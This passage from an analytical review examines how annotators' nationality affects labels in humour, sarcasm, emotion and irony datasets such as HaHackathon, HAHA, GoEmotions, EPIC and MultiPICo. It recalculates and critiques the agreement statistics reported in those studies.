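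Raters also answered two questions about offence. A text was "generally offensive" if it attacked people for belonging to a group or seemed likely to upset many readers. It was "personally offensive" if it hurt the rater or the rater felt hurt on someone else's behalf. The competition used only the general ratings, which had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.518, compared with 0.124 for funniness. Part of the gap is probably because the offence scores also cover ordinary tweets that almost nobody would object to.

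The "I don't get it" answers give some idea of how well the restriction secured shared knowledge. The organisers had chosen American Twitter accounts and removed tweets about US politics, the pandemic and television characters, because topical jokes date quickly. They added 2,000 texts from a collection of conventional jokes. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports that men chose "I don't get it" in 5.8% of their judgments of these jokes and women in 7.4%. The paper cites earlier research in which women were more willing to say they had not understood a joke, so the gap may not reflect a difference in understanding.

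American native speakers of English reported missing the point of a conventional joke in roughly one judgment in fifteen. Some of the jokes may not have been American, because they came from Reddit, where people from any country can post. Without foreign raters, nobody can tell how much higher the figure would have been elsewhere.

### How much Americans differ

The full dataset has 202,369 ratings from 1,821 people. Men gave slightly higher funniness scores than women. When Meaney and colleagues compared the two genders' average scores for texts, the men's was higher in 53.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the gap is about 0.12 standard deviations. The gap was larger for personal offence, where men's average was higher in only 41.5% of pairs.

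Raters aged 26 to 40 gave the highest funniness scores, and those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely not to get a joke. Meaney and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 240 for funniness by age, which shows that the age groups differ but not by how much. With about 121,600 ratings, it corresponds to a Cramér's V of roughly 0.03, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The same calculation for gender gives 0.04. The statistical significance is also less certain than it looks, because the chi-square test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave about 67 on average.

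Small average differences between men's and women's ratings can hide larger ones on particular jokes. One text reads "In my spare time, I help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Men gave it 2.0 for funniness and 0.17 for general offence, while women gave it 1.3 and 2.2. Men were more offended than women by a pun about a Jewish pirate in mourning, yet both genders gave it 1.6 for funniness. Meaney and colleagues picked these examples from the texts with the widest gaps in offence. Each text had only about ten raters of each gender, so some of those gaps are probably due to chance.

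Women rated a text as less funny the more generally offensive they found it. General offensiveness hardly affected men's ratings, which fell only when they were personally offended. The link between offence and lower funniness ratings was stronger among older raters.

The American raters' funniness scores for a typical joke had a variance of 1.79, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Meaney and colleagues asked the competing teams to predict which jokes had a higher variance than that. Five teams tied at 45.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.624, the same scores a program would get by predicting high variance for every joke. The best team reached 49.4% and 0.630. The programs were much better at identifying what Americans regard as a joke, with a best accuracy of 98.2%.

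Meaney later tried to predict individual ratings in doctoral research on the same data. Some of the models received a written description of the rater along with each text, covering age, gender, birthplace, politics, income and personality. In checks during training, this raised the kappa between predicted and actual humour ratings from 0.54 to 0.84. But for 366 raters who were not in the training data, kappa was 0.50 with or without the description, and the best result, 0.55, came from a model that used the text alone. The descriptions were so detailed that they nearly identified each rater, so the models had probably learned to recognise particular people, which did not help them predict the ratings of new ones.

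### Volunteers on the open web

HAHA began at the Universidad de la República in Uruguay. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2018), in *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, collected tweets from fifty comic accounts in Spanish-speaking countries and from the general stream of Spanish tweets. They posted the tweets on a public website and shared the link on social networks. Visitors said whether each tweet was meant to be humorous and, if so, picked one of five emojis to show how funny it was. 1,271 people labelled 27,282 tweets, with about four judgments per tweet.

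The corpus's alpha of 0.571 measures agreement only on whether a tweet was meant to be humorous. For funniness, alpha was 0.163, which Castro and colleagues describe as closer to random annotation. The two figures are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract mentions both kinds of label but gives only the higher figure.

Visitors to the website were not asked where they came from. The published files have an identifier for each session, so a researcher can compare individuals but not countries. Castro and colleagues suggest studying origin, age and gender in future work.

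For the next version, Chiruzzo, Castro and Rosá (2020), in *HAHA 2019 Dataset*, published the website's traffic statistics. Of 793 visitors who stayed beyond the first page, 635 were in Uruguay, 38 in Argentina, 31 in Mexico and 12 in Spain. The tweets came from 18 countries and territories. Although the website was open to the whole Spanish-speaking world, 80% of these visitors were in Uruguay, probably because the organisers had shared the link with people they knew. The statistics show where visitors connected from, which is closer to residence than nationality, and nobody can match them to votes because the files for this version contain only the number of votes for each answer.

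Even the share of visitors may be a poor guide to the labels. In the first round, two people labelled about 13,000 tweets each, and the eleven busiest annotators supplied 47% of the usable judgments. The tastes of those eleven, wherever they lived, probably shaped the corpus more than the nationalities of the other 1,260 did.

A mostly Uruguayan crowd may also have misjudged foreign tweets. The everyday verb *coger* means "to take" in Spain but is a vulgar word for sex in Uruguay, so a Uruguayan could mistake an ordinary sentence from Spain for a dirty joke. HAHA had no "I don't get it" answer, and although volunteers could skip a tweet, they did so only 2.5% of the time. Americans failed to get conventional jokes in their own language more often than that, so some HAHA volunteers probably marked tweets they did not understand as unfunny or not humorous.

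### What a one-country panel gains

Meaney suggested that the mixture of dialects and genres had lowered agreement on funniness among HAHA's annotators. The open website may also have lowered it, since it didn't check whether visitors spoke Spanish and gave unpaid volunteers little reason to be careful. However, the site included test tweets with obvious answers, and the organisers dropped the votes of anyone who got one wrong.

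There is no sign that hiring only Americans made HaHackathon's raters agree more about what is funny. Their alpha for funniness was 0.124, compared with 0.163 and 0.224 for the two versions of HAHA. If mixed nationalities were the main problem, the all-American panel should have agreed much better. It did agree better on intent, with an alpha of 0.736 compared with 0.571 and 0.639, though HaHackathon's stricter filter probably helped. This is not a clean test of one country against many, because the texts were different and HAHA's crowd was itself mostly from one country.

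The number of raters made more difference. A HaHackathon joke has about 18 funniness scores, and by the Spearman-Brown formula their average has a reliability of about 0.72. The average of four scores for a HAHA tweet has a reliability of only 0.54, even with the higher alpha of 0.224. In the forum post *Seems like there is a problem with humor_rating*, moradnejad (2021), a participant in the 2021 HAHA competition, suspected that the ratings were "random or misplaced". The organisers replied that each rating was an average of at least three people's scores and could still vary greatly.

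Using raters from only one country can raise agreement without making the ratings a more valid measure of a joke's general appeal. Suppose that a joke's appeal to everyone accounts for 10% of the variation in scores, its particular appeal to each country for 5%, and individual taste and error for the remaining 85%. Americans share the first two parts, so alpha on an American panel is about 0.15. On a large panel that is half American and half Indian, half of all pairs of raters share only the first part, and alpha falls to about 0.125. The American panel looks more reliable, but a third of what its members agree on is American taste, which their ratings alone can't separate from general appeal.

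Restricting the panel to Americans made sense for Meaney's original purpose of comparing age groups, because it reduced other differences between raters. HaHackathon is more limited as a source of general labels. Its judgments of whether a text is meant to be funny probably carry over fairly well to other English-speaking countries, since people can recognise a set-up and punchline without finding them funny. Its funniness scores, however, reflect the tastes of an American Prolific panel that was mostly white and liberal.

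### Labels that lose their country

Later descriptions of humour datasets tend to leave out the raters' nationality. For example, the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) introduces HaHackathon as "a large English dataset" and says that having many annotators per text highlights subjectivity. It lists the questions the annotators answered but does not mention that they were all American. A developer choosing a dataset from that description could reasonably expect the scores to represent English speakers in general.

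For the 2021 edition of HAHA, the organisers decided to match raters and texts by country, as HaHackathon had done. They chose Mexico because it had the most Spanish-speaking crowdworkers available, but they found so few there that each had to label a larger batch. ODESIA's *Humor rating*, a page that ranks programs on the 2021 data, gives the language as Spanish and describes the target as a tweet's funniness out of five stars, but doesn't mention Mexico.

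By 2026 the organisers of both competitions had begun moving away from fixed funniness scores. SemEval provided no labelled data for its task on generating humour, citing the diversity of humour and the difficulty of evaluating jokes. Annotators instead chose the funnier of two machine-written texts. The latest HAHA competition uses the same kind of pairwise comparison for jokes based on news headlines, according to IberLEF (2026), the evaluation campaign for Spanish and other Iberian languages that hosts it. It ranks the programs by Elo, the chess system in which a player's rating rises with each win and falls with each loss.

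Asking judges to choose between two jokes removes differences in leniency, because a judge who finds both feeble still has to pick one, but differences in taste remain. If Mexican and Uruguayan judges prefer different jokes, the winning program depends on how many judges came from each country, and IberLEF's task page does not list the judges' countries.

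## Indian annotators labelling American sarcasm and emotion

HaHackathon's organisers hired only Americans because they expected foreign raters to miss words and references in American texts. Such misunderstandings are easier to check for with sarcasm than with funniness, because the writer either meant a remark sarcastically or didn't. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016), two Indian linguists labelled tweets and forum posts that already had American labels. The researchers compared the two sets of labels and then trained a program on each.

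The linguists were women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours' experience of annotating English documents. They followed only international news, so they had limited exposure to American culture. They judged 2,278 tweets (506 with the American label "sarcastic") and 5,854 forum posts (742 with that label).

### The American labels

The tweets came from *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* (Riloff, Qadir and colleagues, 2013). Three annotators judged the same 200 tweets, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.82. Each then judged another 1,000 alone, so nearly every "American" tweet label is one person's opinion. Joshi and colleagues call them American, but Riloff and colleagues don't give the annotators' nationality.

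The forum labels came from Mechanical Turk workers with American internet addresses, though Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some may have masked their location. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives a low Krippendorff's alpha, 0.23, for these workers' agreement on sarcasm in the forum collection.

### How far the annotators agreed

Joshi and colleagues call the two linguists Indian1 and Indian2.

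| Pair | Kappa, tweets | Agreement, tweets | Kappa, forum posts | Agreement, forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian1 and Indian2 | 0.686 | 85.8% | 0.700 | 92.6% |
| Indian1 and American label | 0.524 | 80.1% | 0.569 | 89.8% |
| Indian2 and American label | 0.508 | 80.0% | 0.288 | 83.3% |

The two Indian annotators agreed with each other more than either agreed with the American labels. On tweets, they agreed less than the Americans did among themselves (0.686 against about 0.81), although the paper's abstract seems to claim that the Indians agreed more.

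The two Indians, both women over 50 with the same profession and origin, differed greatly in how well they matched the American labels on forum posts. The agreement rates imply that they disagreed on about 430 posts, and that Indian1 matched the American label on more than 90% of those. A researcher who had hired only one of them would have concluded either that Indians understand American forum sarcasm fairly well or that they don't, depending on which woman it was.

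Indian2's agreement with the American labels was 83.3%. Because sarcasm is rare in the collection, an annotator who called every post "not sarcastic" would have matched 87.3% of those labels, with a kappa of zero.

The Indian annotators' results can be compared with an estimate of how well another American would have matched the same labels. If six workers judged each post, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their combined judgment a reliability of 6 × 0.23 / (1 + 5 × 0.23) = 0.64, and one more American worker's answers would correlate with it at about √(0.23 × 0.64) = 0.38. Indian1 did better than that and Indian2 did worse. The estimate is rough, since kappa is not quite a correlation and these posts may have been easier than the rest of the collection. Even so, the forum figures don't clearly show that Indians reproduce American labels less well than other Americans do.

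### Too much sarcasm or too little

Joshi and colleagues also report agreement separately for texts with each American label, so we can work out which way the disagreements went. Indian1 called about 820 tweets sarcastic and Indian2 about 750, compared with 506 in the American labels. In about 745 cases, four fifths of the tweet disagreements, an Indian annotator saw sarcasm where the American label had none. In the other 180 or so, the annotator missed the sarcasm.

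The annotators used the label "sarcastic" at different rates, which by itself lowers kappa. Even if Indian1 had labelled all 506 sarcastic tweets correctly, also labelling about 320 others as sarcastic would have kept her kappa at or below 0.67.

Several things other than culture could explain the extra labels. The linguists knew they were looking for sarcasm and reported growing suspicious of every sentence. Riloff and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not sarcastic" whenever a tweet was unclear without the earlier conversation, but Joshi and colleagues mention no such rule for the Indian annotators.

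The Indian annotators may sometimes have been right. Riloff and colleagues collected 3,200 tweets, half of which had carried the hashtag #sarcasm or #sarcastic, and removed those hashtags before annotation. Their annotators judged only 713 of those 1,600 tweets sarcastic. Some of the rest relied on a link or an earlier tweet for the joke, but their "American" label was still "not sarcastic" when the writer had tagged them as sarcasm. Comparing the Indian labels with the original hashtags would show how many of the supposed errors matched what the writer meant.

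On the forum posts, by contrast, each Indian annotator labelled about 850 posts sarcastic, close to the 742 in the American labels, but the posts were often different ones. Indian1 missed about 240 of the 742 and Indian2 about 440. Being a little stricter or more generous would not have brought either annotator's labels into line with the American ones.

### Missing knowledge and different norms

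Joshi and colleagues give six examples that caused difficulty. One of them, "I have the worlds best neighbors!", would be hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the neighbours. The other five fall roughly into two groups, those where the annotator lacked a fact and those where the annotator had a different idea of what is pleasant or normal.

Missing knowledge is easiest to see with names. One tweet predicts "free flowing football" from West Ham with Carlton Cole and Carroll in attack. The linguists had not heard of these players, so they could not tell that the praise was a joke. But West Ham is a London club, and plenty of Americans would not have known the players either, so the difficulty reflects unfamiliarity with English football more than being Indian.

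A forum post about Terri Schiavo is more clearly American. The writer claims to be certain that she was "fully aware" of what President Bush and the religious right had done for her. Schiavo was a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube became the subject of a national political fight, so a reader who knows the story sees at once that the writer means the opposite. The linguists had to look her up. Another post reads, "So how are those gun free zones working out for you?" It looks like a sincere question unless the reader knows that Americans who oppose gun control use this line to mock bans on carrying firearms in places such as schools.

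The clearest case of different norms is the tweet "Suns out and I'm working,#yay". Riloff and colleagues observe that sarcastic tweets often attach a positive word to a situation most people dislike, and that readers recognise such situations through "cultural norms and stereotypes". A reader who considers a sunny day a treat would think it a pity to spend it at work, and so would take the "yay" as sarcastic. Someone used to Indian heat may prefer to be indoors and could take the "yay" as sincere, even if they understand every word and know the relevant facts about sunshine.

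The cause of the disagreement over "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" is harder to identify. Joshi and colleagues explain that the linguists did not think of a long commute, or of the possibility that "sent home" meant fired, which would make the disagreement mostly a matter of knowledge. A simpler reading is that a shift worker has lost most of a day's pay. A salaried professional in either country might miss that and envy the free afternoon, so the disagreement could reflect occupation as much as nationality.

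Both kinds of misunderstanding can produce a wrong sarcasm label, because the annotator is judging what the writer meant. Telling an annotator that this writer loves sunshine would correct her label without changing how she feels about heat. When annotators rate funniness, however, a difference in norms isn't an error.

Projects can help annotators fill gaps in their knowledge. The linguists looked up words such as "abiogenesis" in a dictionary and slang on Urban Dictionary. They came to understand unfamiliar hashtags after seeing them a few times and then had to recheck their earlier labels, so Joshi and colleagues recommend annotation software that allows corrections.

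The paper does not count how many disagreements each kind of difficulty caused. Its examples are mainly of sarcasm that the Indian annotators missed or doubted, so they cannot account for most of the disagreement on tweets, where these annotators saw more sarcasm than the American labels indicated.

Joshi and colleagues tried to predict from a text's wording whether an Indian annotator would disagree with the American label, so that a project could have Americans label the texts likely to cause disagreement. Their program was right for 67.1% of tweets and 75.7% of forum posts. They consider this effective, but always predicting agreement would have been right more often, for about 80% of tweets and 87% of forum posts.

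### Training on Indian labels

To test whether labels from Indian annotators make a worse classifier, Joshi and colleagues trained one classifier on the American labels and others on each Indian annotator's labels, then tested them all against American labels. They mainly measured AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sarcastic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

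| Training labels | AUC, tweets | AUC, forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.816 | 0.734 |
| Indian (average of two) | 0.771 | 0.669 |

The classifier trained on American labels would rank about 82 out of 100 such pairs of tweets correctly, and the ones trained on Indian labels about 77. Switching to Indian labels reduced the classifier's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, by about 14% on tweets and 28% on forum posts.

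Neither fall was statistically significant (p = 0.221 for tweets and 0.480 for forum posts). If the source of the labels made no difference, falls or rises at least this large would occur in about 22% and 48% of such experiments. Joshi and colleagues take this as good news about Indian labels.

The result is too imprecise to be reassuring. If the p-values refer to AUC and the test was roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.03 to a loss of about 0.12 for tweets, and from a gain of about 0.12 to a loss of about 0.25 for forum posts. A loss of 0.25 would leave the classifier no better than chance. Accuracy, precision, recall and F-score also fell in both collections, but these measures overlap so much that they add little independent evidence.

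Two annotators are too few to represent a country. Each Indian figure is an average of two classifiers, one for each linguist, and the linguists labelled the forum posts so differently that their classifiers may also have differed greatly.

The classifier was also crude, a linear support vector machine that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. It can learn that "#yay" suggests sarcasm, but it lacks the background knowledge needed to recognise why Schiavo's gratitude is absurd. If Indian and American labels differ mainly on texts that depend on such knowledge, a model that uses it could show a larger gap.

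AUC also depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so the Indian annotators' readiness to call tweets sarcastic could make many yes-or-no decisions wrong while hardly changing the AUC. Accuracy on tweets fell from 80.5% to 74.1%, below the 77.8% that a program would get by calling every tweet "not sarcastic".

A fall in performance on American test labels may mean only that the Indian labels were different, not that they were poor. The researchers would have had to test against both countries' labels to find out, as with YodaLib's two classifiers.

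### Emotions in Reddit comments

Four years later, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at Google, used Indian raters on a far larger scale. *GoEmotions* presents 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. The comments came from English-language forums, so the people who wrote them may not have been American.

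Raters chose the emotions they thought the writer was expressing, so "amusement" means the writer seemed amused, not that the rater was. They were not shown the author, forum or earlier conversation. Three people judged each comment, and if no two agreed on any emotion, two more people judged it. For the training data, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, which left 54,263 comments. Two votes out of five were enough to keep a label, so a comment's gold label could include an emotion that most of its raters had not chosen.

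Demszky and colleagues list the raters' origin among the possible biases of their data. In a footnote, they defend using Indian raters by citing earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers' judgments of emotion largely fell along the same dimensions. But that research was about tone of voice, and two groups can share a set of emotional categories while disagreeing about whether a particular Reddit comment is annoyed or joking.

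The labels have since been used to measure emotion in other text. In *AI with Emotions* (2025), for example, researchers asked language models to express particular emotions and used a classifier trained on GoEmotions to check whether they had succeeded. Any habit peculiar to the 82 Indian raters could affect such a check, even though none of them read the models' answers.

Differences in nationality cannot explain most of the disagreement in GoEmotions, because all the raters came from one country. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found from the individual judgments that all raters had chosen the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments. For 6.3%, no two raters shared any label.

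### What an audit can attribute to nationality

In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked native speakers of American English living in the United States to evaluate two sets of labels for the same comments. One set came from GoEmotions' human annotators and the other from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and the evaluators were not told which was which. They preferred GPT-4's labels in 66.4% of votes. They gave 25% of the GoEmotions labels a score of 3 or less out of 7 for accuracy, compared with 14% of GPT-4's.

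Niu and colleagues left out comments on which the two sources agreed exactly and deliberately included more of the rarer emotions, so these figures are not error rates for the whole dataset.

The evaluators who preferred GPT-4's labels to those of GoEmotions' Indian raters also preferred GPT-4 on two other datasets. One was ISEAR, in which people from many countries described occasions when they had felt a given emotion. Its labels record what the writers themselves reported feeling, yet the evaluators preferred GPT-4's answer in 60.7% of votes. Their preference therefore doesn't establish that an original label was wrong, or that the Indian raters misread American comments. GPT-4's share of the votes was only about six percentage points higher on GoEmotions than on ISEAR. Niu and colleagues suspect that GoEmotions' long list of emotions tired its raters, since ISEAR had only seven.

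Some of their other data fits this explanation. They had new American annotators label several hundred GoEmotions comments, with three people per comment. These annotators also disagreed a great deal, and more so when the list of emotions was longer. The overlap between two people's choices, as a share of all the emotions either had chosen, averaged 0.29 with a list of 11 emotions and 0.20 with a list of 30.

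These American labels could support a much better test of nationality. The individual Indian judgments are public, so a researcher could check whether an American and an Indian agree less about a comment than two Americans or two Indians do. The two groups worked from slightly different lists, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would account for disagreement between people in the same country.

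Comparing GoEmotions with another emotion dataset is a less reliable way to look for national differences. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained a model to imitate the labelling of several datasets and ran it on the same 2,765 texts. It labelled 7.6% of them fearful when imitating GoEmotions and 70.8% when imitating BRIGHTER, a collection of social media posts. But the two sets of scores ranked the texts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.897, and Öhman and Koufakou trace much of the gap to how often the label occurs in each training set. The gap is therefore weak evidence that GoEmotions' Indian raters see little fear.

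There is some direct evidence that Indians label emotions differently. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in India, the United States and four other countries how they would feel in 400 situations, such as failing to tip a waiter. At least five people per country answered each question, and the country's label was set by majority vote. India's labels differed noticeably from the other countries' labels. They matched Germany's in only 29% of the situations, while the most similar pairs of countries matched in 55%.

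But the researchers had chosen situations likely to divide cultures, and Indians answered in Hindi while Americans answered in English. Annotators also reported their own feelings, so different norms would lead directly to different answers, whereas GoEmotions raters had to infer someone else's feelings. The researchers didn't compare two panels from the same country, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch would have appeared between two groups of five Indians.

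## Irony judged by annotators from many countries

Joshi and colleagues had only two Indian annotators, so they could not separate the effect of nationality from the two women's individual habits. Later researchers recruited a group of annotators from each of several countries and gave everyone texts from all of those countries. *EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) did this for irony in English, and *MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to nine languages.

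EPIC (English Perspectivist Irony Corpus) contains 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each exchange is a post and a reply, and annotators labelled the reply as ironic or not ironic. In one exchange, someone asks atheists what gives their lives meaning, and the reply is "Meat, chips, bread and beer".

### The annotators

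Frenda and colleagues hired native English speakers through Prolific and kept the work of 74 people, 14 from the United States and 15 from each of the other countries. Each person judged about 200 exchanges, and each exchange received about five votes.

The researchers selected annotators by residence for four of the countries. Prolific had no available annotators living in India, so the researchers recruited Indian nationals instead, who presumably lived abroad. Few people in India speak English as a first language, so the requirement for native speakers narrowed the group further. Both choices probably made the Indian annotators more like the other annotators than a typical group of Indians would be.

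EPIC's test for careless work was lenient. Each new item had a 1% chance of being a check, such as an instruction to answer "yes", and annotators passed if they got at least half of their checks right. Over 200 items, a person would see two checks on average, and about one person in eight would see none. Someone who saw two checks and clicked at random would pass the test three times out of four. Some of the disagreement in EPIC may come from inattention.

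### What the majority vote removes

Annotators disagreed on two thirds of the exchanges (2,010). Casola and colleagues, who reuse EPIC as the English part of their corpus, report that 31% of the English votes were for "ironic". If annotators had voted at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 84% of the exchanges with five votes. The actual disagreement was lower, so the annotators shared some sense of what irony is, but a fairly weak one.

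Majority voting also made irony look rarer. Only 649 exchanges, or 22%, got the majority label "ironic", and another 233 were tied.

Frenda and colleagues examined whose views the majority labels represent by calculating Cohen's kappa between each annotator's votes and the majority labels for the same exchanges. Kappa averaged 0.413 for Indian annotators and 0.500 for Irish annotators (p = 0.062). It averaged 0.414 for annotators who described themselves as Asian and 0.493 for those who described themselves as White (p = 0.026). Men and women hardly differed, at 0.466 and 0.478. All these figures overstate agreement with other people, because each majority includes the annotator's own vote.

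The gap between Indian and Irish annotators is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, so it doesn't establish that the groups differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, inferred from the p-value, runs from about zero to 0.18.

The evidence is even weaker if the researchers singled out India and Ireland after seeing the results. Five countries make ten pairs, and Frenda and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. If annotators from all five countries matched the majority equally well, the widest of the ten gaps would still be this large in roughly 30% of such studies.

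The gap between Asian and White annotators is significant at the 5% level, so it is better evidence that the majority label fits some groups less well. But it is not an independent second finding, because the panel's 18 Asian annotators probably included most of its 15 Indian annotators. The two gaps are almost the same size, so the lower p-value may only reflect the larger groups. We cannot tell from either p-value whether the cause is culture, experience of English or another difference between the groups.

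Individual annotators differed more than these averages did. The India–Ireland p-value implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 among people of the same nationality, against a gap of 0.087 between the two averages. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Indian annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Irish one about three times in ten.

Indian annotators matched the majority less well, though they labelled a similar share of exchanges ironic. *Does Anyone see the Irony here?*, a follow-up by Frenda, Lo and colleagues (2023), puts that share at 29% for India, within a range from 26% for Ireland and the United States to 33% for Australia. If the gap in kappa is real, it comes mostly from which replies Indian annotators found ironic.

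In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, a study of 46 datasets, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that models built to predict individual annotators' ratings did worse for annotators who disagreed more with others.

### How much the recorded traits explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated that annotators' recorded traits, such as age, gender and nationality, together explain 9.1% of the variation in EPIC's votes. Adding differences between texts raised this to 28.9%.

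Nationality is only one of the traits behind the 9.1%, so its own share is probably smaller. With many trait categories and only 74 people, some of the 9.1% may also reflect individuals who happened to choose "ironic" readily. *Who and What?* shows how much such individual differences can matter, since no recorded trait had a clear effect of its own in two datasets of harmful language once the analysis gave each annotator a personal baseline.

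However, Hu and Collier's model captures only differences in leniency. It leaves unexplained any differences between groups in which replies they find ironic, so nationality could matter more than the 9.1% suggests.

### Models trained on one country's votes

Frenda and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the language model BERT on each group's majority-vote labels, then had all the models label the same 553 test replies. Any two country models matched on 88% to 97% of the replies. Models for different generations matched on 71% to 87%, and the models for men and women matched on 85%.

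This seems to show that age affects the perception of irony more than nationality does, and Frenda and colleagues do find more variation by age. But much of the matching could be due to chance, because only 110 of the 553 test replies had the gold label "ironic".

Researchers in the follow-up rebuilt all 11 models and counted how many labelled each reply ironic. The counts imply that an average model labelled about 56 replies, or 10%, ironic. Two models that each labelled a random 10% ironic would match on 82% of replies by chance. After correcting for chance, a match of 88% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.33, and a match of 97% to 0.83.

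The country models may have used the "ironic" label even less often than average, which would make their high agreement less impressive. The models for baby boomers and Generation Y (annotators aged about 26 to 41) differed on 29% of the replies, so the shares of replies they labelled ironic must add up to at least 29%. Part of the difference between the age and country results could therefore come from how often the models predicted irony.

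The training sets were also small. Each country's set had between 1,175 and 1,377 exchanges, and the researchers held back a fifth of them for testing. Indians cast about one vote per exchange on average, so many labels in the "Indian" set were probably one person's opinion. The baby boomers' set had only 441 exchanges, labelled by three people. Leaving out the model trained on it raises the lowest match between generations from 71% to 79%, which is still below the lowest match between countries.

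Chance differences between small training sets seem more likely than culture to explain the pattern among the countries. The Indian and Australian models matched most often, at 97%, and the Irish and British models least often, at 88%. But Indian annotators had the lowest reported agreement with the majority, and Ireland and Britain share a lot of television and comedy. Training two models on random groups of 15 annotators would show how much they differ when nationality plays no part.

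If the models had learned national senses of irony, each should have predicted its own country's labels best. Only the British model scored higher on its own country's test labels than on the shared gold labels, with an F1 of 0.533 against 0.507. The Indian model scored 0.432 on Indian labels and 0.466 on the gold labels. The comparison is imperfect because labels based on one or two votes are noisier and so harder to predict.

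Frenda and colleagues put more weight on precision, the share of a model's "ironic" predictions that match the labels. Most models had higher precision on their own group's labels. But 26% to 33% of the replies in the country sets were ironic, compared with 20% in the shared test set. A higher share of ironic replies raises precision even if a model has learned nothing specific to the country.

The follow-up also examined which kinds of wording each model associated with irony. The American and Australian models associated it more with negative sentiment, the Irish one with contrasting emotions, and the Indian one with words that connect parts of a discussion. Each model labelled only a few dozen replies ironic, and just 26 replies were labelled ironic by at least five of the 11 models, so these patterns are weak evidence about how Irish or Indian people read.

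### Nine languages and a measure of polarisation

MultiPICo (Multilingual Perspectivist Irony Corpus) has 18,778 exchanges and 506 annotators, again averaging about five votes per exchange. The languages are Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The instructions defined irony as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning, but also asked annotators to mark irony as they perceived it. Researchers have since used the corpus to test newer models, including in the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025).

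Casola and colleagues wanted to know which traits divide annotators. They used the polarisation index that Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019), in *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, had introduced. The index is high when people within each group agree with each other but the annotators as a whole do not:

P = (average agreement within the groups) × (1 − agreement among all annotators)

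For a yes-or-no question, agreement is the square of the difference between the two vote shares. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the votes split evenly.

*Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) gives an example that also works for nationality. Suppose three Indian annotators all call a reply ironic, while one Irish annotator calls it ironic and two do not. Agreement is 1 among the Indians and (1/3 − 2/3)² = 0.11 among the Irish. Four of the six annotators chose "ironic", so overall agreement is (4/6 − 2/6)² = 0.11. The index is (1 + 0.11)/2 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.49. If all three Irish annotators had chosen "not ironic", it would be 1.

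*MultiPICo* and the later paper by Akhtar and colleagues both print the agreement formula the wrong way round, so that a unanimous group would score 0, but their worked examples fit the version given here. In one example from *MultiPICo*, someone curses Zeus for making them mortal, and another user replies, "Damn you Zeus!" Two men found the reply ironic and two women did not, which gives an index of 1 for gender.

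### Irony from the annotator's own country

A reader from the same country as the writer may recognise irony that foreigners miss. To look for such cases, Casola and colleagues took the replies that most annotators of one nationality called ironic, and calculated the index for that nationality against everyone else. The index is 0.64 if one Indian calls a reply ironic and four annotators from other countries do not, and 0 if all five call it ironic.

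Indian annotators differed most from the others on Indian texts, where their index averaged 0.50, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 on texts from the other four countries. Casola and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural background affects the recognition of irony. The pattern is consistent with Indians catching local references and turns of phrase that others miss.

But Indian texts also divided other groups. For replies to these texts that Australian annotators found ironic, the index was 0.46, compared with 0.45 for British annotators and 0.42 for Irish ones. The Australian and British figures were also higher than those groups' figures for texts from any other country. Indian exchanges may be harder to interpret, perhaps because outsiders lack the context and guess. Only the Americans, at 0.32, did not show this pattern clearly.

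Results for the other nationalities give little support to a general effect of shared origin. Mexicans stood apart most on Mexican texts and Germans on German ones, but Australians stood apart least on Australian texts and Spaniards least on texts from Spain. Across English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, the index was highest on home texts for 6 of the 17 nationalities, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

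Some texts may also be assigned to the wrong country. Casola and colleagues inferred a text's origin from the location attached to the tweet or from the Reddit forum, and they treated the general forum AskReddit as American although people from many countries post there. This would make any advantage that Americans have in judging American irony harder to detect. A forum about one country, such as the one for India, is a better guide to a text's origin.

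Unlike the tweets that Joshi and colleagues used, these exchanges had no hashtags to show what the writer meant. When only the Indian annotators see irony in an Indian reply, they may be right, or they may be reading irony into a sincere remark. Asking the writers would show whether the majority vote is removing a national preference or correct readings by the people best placed to make them.

### ChatGPT and younger annotators

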